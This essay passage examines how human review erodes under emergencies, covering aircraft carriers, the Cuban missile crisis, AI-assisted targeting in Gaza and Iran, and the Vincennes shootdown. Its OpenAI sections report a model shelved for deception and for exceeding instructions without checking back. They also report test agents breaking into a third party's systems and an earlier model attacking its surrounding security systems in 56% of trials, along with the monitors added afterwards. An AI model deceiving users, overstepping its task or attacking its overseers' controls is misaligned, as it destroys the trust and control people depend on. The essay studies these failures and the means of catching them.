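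In April 1987 the carrier Enterprise reached its 250,000th such landing. Those landings had required about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. If the risk was the same at every landing, that record rules out a loss rate from this cause above about one in 83,000 landings. NASA's 24 safe flights could not rule out a loss rate of one in nine. But the crew did not record errors that somebody caught in time, so the figure describes all the checks together and does not show how often any single listener misses an error.

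Several other practices protect these checks from pressure. Units on a carrier normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another unit fails, and most officers know several jobs besides their own. An employer that cuts its reviewers until they can only just clear the caseload has no such reserve. Everyone aboard is also teaching or learning most of the time. Rochlin and his co-authors, citing the organisational theorist Karl Weick, regard stability and routine as threats to reliability because they make people careless. On a carrier, new officers keep questioning the procedures and old chiefs keep defending them, so neither group can approve things by habit for long. The Navy also changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated a better one at sea, so operators of advanced radars still logged data in grease pencil.

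Air traffic controllers instead keep aircraft at least five miles apart, far more than they usually need, and few controllers leave the job. This spacing requires extra airspace, while the carrier's method requires extra people. A company with cheaper rivals might be unable to afford either, as the competition argument holds. The Navy doesn't have to undercut competitors, and its deck crews would be among the first people hurt by their own mistakes.

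Even the Navy's practices weakened slightly when money was short. It cut one carrier's training period before deployment by "only" two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They succeeded, but the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers also describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready, and they accept that it will trade some safety for speed in wartime. Their evidence comes from hard peacetime work, so it can't show how far the practices would survive a war. It is also narrower than the term "high-reliability organisation" suggests. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, points out that the original studies covered units such as flight operations, which may not represent the rest of the ship.

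### What the Air Force improvised in October 1962

The political scientist Scott Sagan chose a harder test, the safety of American nuclear weapons. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) set high-reliability theory against Perrow's, as Purcell explains in a review of the same title. Nuclear forces should favour high-reliability theory, since they have money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan nevertheless found a series of close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert after discovering Soviet missiles in Cuba.

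When the crisis began, builders at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were preparing sites for 150 Minuteman missiles, a new type that could reach the Soviet Union. They had finished the underground works and installed the equipment for only the first group. According to an account published by the base, the Air Force unit there had accepted these missiles before Boeing technicians had finished testing them, and nobody was entirely sure they would work. General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, ordered the unit's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them anyway. His airmen had to "kluge the system", or improvise, and the first Minuteman went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October.

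Sagan worried that such haste weakened the safeguards against an unauthorised launch. The emergency argument could justify the haste only if waiting for the tests would have done great harm. But the United States already had bombers and older missiles on alert, so one more missile that might not work probably added little to its defence. An unauthorised launch could have started the war that the alert was meant to deter.

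Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) draws on Sagan's book to describe a different kind of mistake. When the alert began, an Atlas missile stood ready for a test at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The Air Force fitted other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads, then launched the test missile over the Pacific anyway. If the Soviet Union had known about the warheads, it might have taken the launch for the start of an attack. This mistake didn't require anyone to relax a check. The base was following a peacetime schedule that had become dangerous, much as the helicopter crews over Iraq followed habits that had been harmless for years.

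The same blog post also mentions a check that worked. Three officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo while the US Navy was using depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, voted no, which was enough to stop the launch.

The crisis ended without an accidental launch or nuclear explosion. An optimist can reasonably count that as a success, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, explains why it proves less than it seems. Designers build nuclear weapons systems so that several things must go wrong before a weapon launches or explodes by accident, and in most past incidents only one or two did. But each fault leaves fewer working safeguards, and the time pressure and confusion of a crisis make the remaining ones more likely to fail.

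Suppose a system has five safeguards and each fails independently one time in ten. All five will fail together one time in 100,000. If a crisis disables two of them, the chance that the rest all fail is one in 1,000, a hundredfold increase. Yet 999 out of 1,000 such crises would still end without an accident, and the officers involved would have good reason to feel that their system had worked.

### Whether high-reliability theory can be wrong

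The carrier study suggests an answer to Sagan. After a refit, a carrier's crew spend weeks handling single aircraft, then many more weeks handling gradually denser traffic, and Rochlin and colleagues saw the risk rise when the Navy cut just two weeks of this. They would therefore have expected trouble at Malmstrom, where nobody could work up to full operations gradually and a crew had to improvise a new missile into service in days. On this reading, 1962 shows what happens to an organisation without the right practices, and is not evidence against the claim about organisations that have them.

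If an organisation loses the high-reliability label as soon as it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory. In 2001, for example, the American submarine Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese fishing vessel. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for safety in anaesthesia, a sonar operator and a technician had failed to question their commander, although their job descriptions required them to. The newsletter concludes that the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

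A fairer version would predict that organisations with these practices have fewer accidents than similar ones without them, under the same pressure. Rochlin and colleagues made one such prediction about the Soviet navy, which was fitting out a large carrier but had a more rigid hierarchy and far less on-the-job training. Rochlin and colleagues expected it to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western levels of activity, and to lose lives unless it was remarkably lucky. But in 1987 they had no matched group of worse-run carriers to compare with the ones they had visited.

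Sagan remained unconvinced. In *On the Brink*, a review of a later book on nuclear accidents, he writes that accidents will happen and that American nuclear policy too often seems to assume otherwise.

His argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, where even a very rare failure would be intolerable. Where a system does the same thing thousands of times and people can learn from small errors, the carriers are stronger evidence than anything from 1962. Deployed AI systems share features of both cases. A review team may handle thousands of similar cases a week, as a deck crew does, but its tools change much faster than the Navy's. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck". Reviewers who had just learned how one model tends to fail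 would have to start again with the next.

### When the owner wants control

A less demanding argument for optimism is that even ordinary commanders and companies want AI systems that do as they are told. An officer can't plan an attack around a drone that chooses its own objective, and a software company will lose customers if its agent deletes their files. As AI systems act more independently, their owners should be willing to pay more for ways to restrain them, in which case competition could reward keeping them under control.

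OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

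Those faults would have mattered to customers as well as to safety researchers. The model's main attraction was that it could do more work without human help, and a user who leaves an agent alone for hours needs to trust its account of what it did. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

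OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch in a crowded market because of its own staff's tests counts against the strongest form of the competition argument, in which a company that holds back is overtaken. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and the delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to offer. Political pressure also favoured caution at the time. OpenAI made its announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as Beaumont notes, amid a wider push within the industry to slow down.

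Testing before release is also different from oversight in use. A company may reject a bad model and still let its customers stop reviewing what a good one does. An owner's wish for control protects other people only when their interests match the owner's. Cigna had excellent control over its claims system, which did what the company had built it to do. But patients needed someone to check whether a denial was right, which would have slowed down a system that Cigna was satisfied with.

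### A check that came back stronger

OpenAI had already tightened its controls that summer after a failure of its own. In July, AI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it isolated its test environments better and expanded its monitoring. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls. Some larger training runs stayed paused for longer, and OpenAI restarted one of them on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

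OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. It gave its models the hardest tasks from the original hacking exercise, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried to attack those systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The Navy reuses failures similarly in its operations manuals, which Rochlin and his co-authors describe as a book of historical errors.

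For customers, OpenAI added automatic monitors that examine Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the model continues, while in other products the task stops. The review restores human oversight when the monitor flags an action, and it should be less tiring than approving every command.

At least some of the new checks remained after the immediate alarm had passed. In mid-November, four months after the incident, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses involving tools. All this comes from OpenAI's own statements, and four months is too short to show whether the checks will last. Vaughan's history of the O-rings covers more than four years, and NASA lost Columbia 17 years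 after Challenger, despite the reforms in between.

The summer's results also did not carry over to the next model. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far and praised its respect for the limits of a task. Four weeks later OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its instructions. A company that had relaxed its testing because of the first result would have missed this problem. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). The dates alone can't show whether the company had fixed the fault or become more willing to accept it.

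### When a temporary loss becomes permanent

A ratchet is a change made under pressure that nobody reverses when the pressure ends. The effort of restarting review can be enough to keep it from returning, even if everyone still believes in it.

Suppose a company dismisses 20 reviewers during a rush. Afterwards, having reviewers would be worth $25,000 a month more than their wages. But recruiting and training 20 new people would cost $15,000 each, or $300,000 in total, which would take a year to recover. If the managers expect another rush in six months and would dismiss the reviewers again then, rehiring would lose money. The company then goes without review in the quiet months too, even though it would have been better off in those months if it had kept its reviewers. If it had instead lent them to another department and could bring them all back for $10,000, it would recover that cost in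 under two weeks.

Whether oversight returns therefore depends partly on what happens to the reviewers in the meantime. The Navy can rebuild a carrier's crew after every refit because experienced chief petty officers bring their knowledge from ship to ship. An organisation that has let its experts go, or let their skills decline in the way Bainbridge described, may no longer have people who can follow the rule once it is restored.

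Regaining control also depends on whether someone has to act to restore the check. A carrier's crew must show before each deployment that they can work safely, so the Navy retrains them even if it hasn't noticed that standards have slipped. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI will take effect on fixed dates unless legislators intervene again. Hegseth's wartime approach has no end date, so an official who thinks the emergency is over would have to persuade the department to slow down.

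OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, then withdrew access when the model failed in ways that its tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access only after it had written new tests, begun monitoring whole sequences of actions and given users more control. Staff who wanted the model back therefore had a reason to finish the safeguards, an incentive that is missing when an organisation drops a check and keeps the system running.

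The clearest recoveries, at OpenAI and at NASA after Challenger, followed failures nobody could overlook. The improvised Minutemen caused no disaster, and a benefits office may never learn that it wrongly rejected people who didn't appeal. When errors stay hidden, managers see the time they saved and have little reason to bring a reviewer back. They may have to look for errors, for example by having someone recheck a random sample of cases decided during the rush.

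Loosening a check later doesn't always weaken oversight. OpenAI expected Astra's monitors to interrupt some legitimate work, and it plans to adjust them to reduce unnecessary stops. Fewer false alarms could help users take the remaining alarms seriously, but interruptions could also fall because the monitors let more unauthorised actions through. To check, OpenAI would have to plant violations and measure how many the monitors and users still catch after each adjustment.

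Keeping a review procedure does not prove that a company has kept oversight. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about an artillery drill in which one soldier had a task that no one could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognised that he was holding the horses. The army had long since stopped using horses to pull the guns. When a company reinstates a reviewer after a crisis, her role can be similarly obsolete if the software now acts before her approval arrives.

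## Did war loosen the checks on targeting systems? Gaza and Iran

Few tasks put human review under more pressure than choosing targets for air strikes, where mistakes kill people. Armies keep most of the evidence secret, but reporters have reconstructed a good deal about two campaigns, Israel's in Gaza from October 2023 and the American one in Iran from February 2026. In both, software helped find or sort targets and officers approved the strikes, so a human was always formally in the loop.

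### The order of 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. the Israeli military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. A New York Times investigation, Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, made the order public. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more.

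Officers now needed a senior commander's approval only when the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school, and they regularly got it. A second order, on the night of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials called this a cap, though a West Point scholar warned that officers might read it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later.

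The evidence for the orders is strong. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets, and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. Most spoke anonymously. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods had consistently complied with the law. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared a further invasion from Lebanon. The emergency was not a pretext that afternoon, since Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, but it is harder to see why it required bombing a low-ranking fighter at home with his family.

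When the air force targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2014, officers first phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. The order of 7 October 2023 made such warnings optional, and officers rarely used them afterwards. On 10 October, a bomb hit a house al-Najjar was visiting, with no warning. According to his brother, it killed him and 20 members of his extended family, the youngest two months old. Kingsley's account of that strike does not mention AI.

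### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Under the new rules, officers needed more targets than their usual methods could supply. In earlier wars they had worked through a "target bank" of hundreds of people and places analysts had already researched. This time the air force used up much of the list within days, and five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. Intelligence units turned to software that cross-referenced phone calls, satellite images and mobile signals.

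The best-known system is Lavender. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the person was a man. According to the magazine's sources, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

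At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman the system had marked as a fighter, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. On this account, the reviewers had authority and perhaps skill, but neither the time nor the information to catch most errors.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kingsley's sources give each side some support. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, and six officers said the databases sometimes held outdated information. In some units, officers accepted a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three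 officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told The New York Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

Both versions could be true, because an army can require verification while some units, short of time and pressed for targets, skip it. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. This would fit Snook's practical drift, but a few weeks is a short time for drift, and the pressure alone may explain the variation. The 20-second figure comes from testimony about some reviewers, not from measurements across the army. The 10% error rate also does not mean that a tenth of the people killed were wrongly identified, because the sources do not show how many errors later checks caught or which names led to a strike.

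### Separating the rule from the software

The 1 p.m. order and the use of Lavender did different kinds of harm. Suppose an army bombs 100 supposed fighters at home, each strike also kills four relatives or neighbours, and the list of names is wrong 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, apart from the error rate. The strikes kill 10 people whom the software wrongly identified and 400 bystanders. With a perfect list, the 10 would live but the 400 would still die, since four deaths per strike is well within the limit of 20. If officers could strike only when the man was alone, 10 civilians would die with the same faulty list.

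In each strike, the rule matters far more than the software's errors. But without the software, the army might have found only 20 of those 100 men in the time available, and 80 bystanders would have died instead of 400. Lavender's largest effect may therefore have been to supply enough names for the army to use the new rule on a huge scale, and improving its accuracy would not have changed that.

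A cruder tool, used to estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger, also did damage. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to judge how many people had left each one. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. They could get a better estimate by tracing the phones of a building's known residents, but this could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for such careful surveillance.

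On 16 November 2023, a strike near Gaza City hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The neighbourhood was largely empty, so the model would have estimated that only a few people were inside. But 52 people were sheltering there, and at least 42 died, according to two surviving brothers. The military said it had been aiming at a tunnel.

Estimates also went out of date. In another strike that month, no one had checked the target's location for seven hours. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. The military rarely counted the civilian dead afterwards, according to 11 officers, so the people using the model could hardly learn how wrong it was. American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about it repeatedly from November, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check more carefully with drones. Little or nothing changed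 for at least several weeks.

The leadership later restored some of the restraint. On 5 November it began to require special permission for strikes on low-ranking militants that endangered more than 10 civilians, unless the militants posed an imminent threat to Israeli infantry. It tightened the rules again in January, but at the end of 2024 they were still far looser than before the war. It would be premature to call this a ratchet, because the war was still going on, but if the recovery view were right, more of the restraint should have returned by then.

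### A before-and-after count in Somalia

The American military's use of AI raises the same puzzle, starting several years earlier. Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find objects and people in drone footage and other surveillance. Google worked on it at first but pulled out in 2018 after protests. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, which gathers many sources of intelligence on one screen and helps officers choose targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, looked for signs of how the technology affected civilians in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017.

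Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
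| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths can be attributed to the larger number of strikes and 19 to deadlier ones. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but that rise may be due to chance. If the true rate had not changed, a gap that large would still appear around a quarter of the time.

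The study cannot show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. Shabibi has no comparison group, such as a country where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive, and the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI. The period before Maven also includes some months under the looser rules, which makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret.

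The count does undermine the promise that better detection would make the war safer for civilians, since a large improvement should have been visible despite all these other changes. Supporters of military AI still have a reasonable case for the future. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian deaths, thinks AI could help armies improve their record as long as people remain accountable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

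A detection can lead to an attack even when a person makes the decision, as happened in Syria in 2019. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim. Maven had apparently detected the vehicle correctly, but someone still had to find out who was in it.

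### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that at least 165 people died, including teachers and parents. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. By mid-March, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026).

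The Pentagon has not published its full review. Bloomberg described the findings in September, citing officials involved in the review, and Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan openly opposes the administration, and his headline goes further than the findings, in which reliance on AI was a factor alongside old intelligence and staff cuts.

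The first problem was outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, across from a naval base, and American databases still listed the site as military. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, also describes a note that never got through. In March, The New York Times (2026) offered one reason nobody had looked again. Iran's navy was a top priority for President Trump in this war, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries.

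The mistake therefore predated the war by years and did not require AI. The war mattered because it left very little time to catch the mistake. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to military figures cited by Vision of Humanity, or about 300 a day after the first day. The school was therefore hit on by far the busiest day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes rather than hours.

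Accounts differ on whether anybody saw a warning. Three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). But Bloomberg reported that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not do so for Minab.

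Officers who clicked past a warning would have knowingly taken a risk to save time, whereas officers who took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound would have shown automation bias and may not have known there was a risk. Both could have happened if one screen showed a general alert about the age of the data and another showed no specific alert about the school. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine asked why officials had ignored the analyst's concerns and what procedure existed for reviewing a target after someone had raised a doubt, and he requested answers by 14 August (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). The investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, in which an official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years.

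### What Maven did and did not do

Nobody seriously disputes that the military used Maven heavily. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them. The dispute is over whether it had any part in this error. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, early speculation that an AI had picked the school by itself was wrong. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also thinks a person made the final call.

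He is probably right that a person made the final decision, as a person also did at Cigna, but human approval is a meaningful check only if the approver has a practical chance of noticing a mistake. The officer who approved the Minab target had little chance of noticing that it was a school, because there were 1,000 targets that day and the correction was stored somewhere else.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference may be small in practice, because an officer who has a minute for each point of interest may treat it as a target. Neither report shows that Claude had any role in Minab.

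Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The update suggests that software could have made the comparison that nobody made for the school, though it isn't an admission of fault, since companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause. If staff already expected Maven to catch stale data before it had that function, they will rely on it even more now, and the new checks will still miss any correction that sits in an unconnected system.

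According to Erfan, a UN mission found that the strike probably met the legal definition of a war crime. The finding is about the attack and those responsible for it, and it could be correct whichever of the earlier checks had failed.

### The people who had already gone

The Pentagon's civilian-protection specialists might have caught the mistake whatever Maven did. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian casualties, which created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in military headquarters. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the plan was making progress until 2025. After February of that year, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Hegseth never announced a decision on them, but the Pentagon ended funding for parts of the work. The plan still officially existed,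 just as the rule requiring review stayed in place in the other cases where an organisation had lost its reviewers.

According to officials cited by Bloomberg, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people department-wide. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military also stopped funding a civilian-harm database that could have helped verify reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The former head of harm assessments at the Center called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security concludes from the same report that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law, but notes concerns about whether the inspector general's office is still politically independent.

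A team of ten might have saved the school in Minab, but it could not have checked every target at that pace. If each person took half an hour per target and worked twelve hours, the team would have reviewed 240 of the first day's 1,000 targets, and one person would have reviewed 24. If they picked targets at random, the full team had about a 24% chance of looking at Minab and the one remaining official about 2.4%. Both estimates are crude. The team could have started before the war and would surely have begun with sites in towns, so its real chance may have been much better. A recent satellite photograph would have been enough to raise a doubt.

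The cuts also complicate the idea that war eroded the check, because they began about a year before the attack on Iran. Hegseth's January strategy, with its instruction to weigh risks as if at war, came seven weeks before the attack. The war exposed a shortage of reviewers, but American officials had already removed most of them as a matter of policy. In Gaza, by contrast, an attack led the army to loosen its rules within hours.

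### Rules, staff, tempo or trust

The deaths can't be divided into a share for each of these causes, because their effects multiply. Suppose one target in every 500 on a list is a civilian site. An army that strikes 100 targets a day and catches 80% of these mistakes will hit a civilian site about every 25 days. If it strikes 1,000 a day and catches only 20%, it will hit one or two every day, forty times as many. The higher volume accounts for a factor of ten and the weaker review for a factor of four. One can still ask which change, if reversed, would have saved the most people.

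For Gaza, the best evidence that war loosened the checks is the change in the army's rule on civilian harm. The new rule was written down and dated, the army admits the change, and the effect appeared at once. Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period anywhere in its records. Software then let the army keep applying the rule after it ran out of vetted targets. The evidence that officers trusted Lavender too much is serious but comes from a few units, and the bystanders would have died even if every target had been identified correctly.

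At Minab, a different limit on civilian deaths would probably have made no difference, because according to every American account nobody knew there were children in the building. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 attack that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The age of the error in the database supports the conclusion stated in her title. The American campaign in Yemen in 2025 also suggests that tempo alone is not to blame. The campaign took seven weeks to carry out a little over 1,000 strikes, yet the military has accepted that two attacks killed 80 civilians at a port and 68 at a detention centre (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

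Still, the pace of operations seems to have determined whether anyone had a chance to correct the old mistake. By contrast, someone caught the error in the AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which CNN described in September, before anyone boarded the ship. That report concerned a single ship and risked a war with China, so it presumably got more attention than one entry among a thousand. Little is known about how the error was found, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

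Trust in the software has the least evidence of the four. It rests on what some Central Command staff reportedly expected of Maven, while CNN's sources point instead to officials who ignored warnings. The unpublished review may contain the answer if it records which alerts appeared, who dismissed them and how long each approval took. To answer the wider question, researchers would need the Pentagon to disclose which strikes used AI, so that they could compare them with strikes made without it under the same rules and at the same pace.

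## Can a person stay in control when seconds or radio links run out?

The school in Minab could not move, so an officer could have taken another hour to check the target. But a warship's crew may have only a few minutes to judge an approaching aircraft, and a drone pilot who has lost the radio link can't intervene. In situations like these last two, physical limits as well as policy can keep a person from making the decision.

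### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian planes. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the plane down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once but leaves the crew to identify them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had told their captain, Will Rogers.

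| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Route | Inside its air corridor | Turning off its route to attack |

The F-14 report began with a real signal, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield to read the airliner's code, and the setting stayed there as the plane flew away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer tried to check by having a sailor look for the flight in the published timetable. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late.

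The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last minute before Rogers fired, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the same figures in front of him but passed the report on without checking them. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought the most likely cause was stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure an attack is coming rejects data that don't fit.

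The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi missile had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf the year before, intelligence had warned of an Iranian assault that holiday weekend, and the aircraft ignored repeated radio warnings. Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. He had permission to shoot at 20 miles and held off, but by 10 miles a hostile plane could have launched a missile at him, so he had less than a minute for the final decision. The crew still had time to check the aircraft's altitude, which takes a second or two to read off a console, but the captain was focused on the gunboats and his adviser saw no reason to doubt his colleagues.

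The crew of the Vincennes overrode correct data from their equipment rather than trusting it too much, which supports the view that a frightened operator is the weakest part of the system. But the equipment made the mistake easier. The four large screens that Rogers and his officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so they had to find it on a smaller display in the middle of a battle. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdown to this kind of design. Contractors typically fixed the requirements for military software years in advance and heard from its users only in late testing, when changing the basic design was too expensive.

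Correct data might not have saved the plane. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report settled the matter, while Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe had a stake in the question because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its corridor. Standing orders also told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner had to prove it was harmless, and this one never answered the radio. Crist had that order corrected. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

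### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's ground-based Patriot air-defence system can fire without anyone's approval, which Aegis did not do that day. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop.

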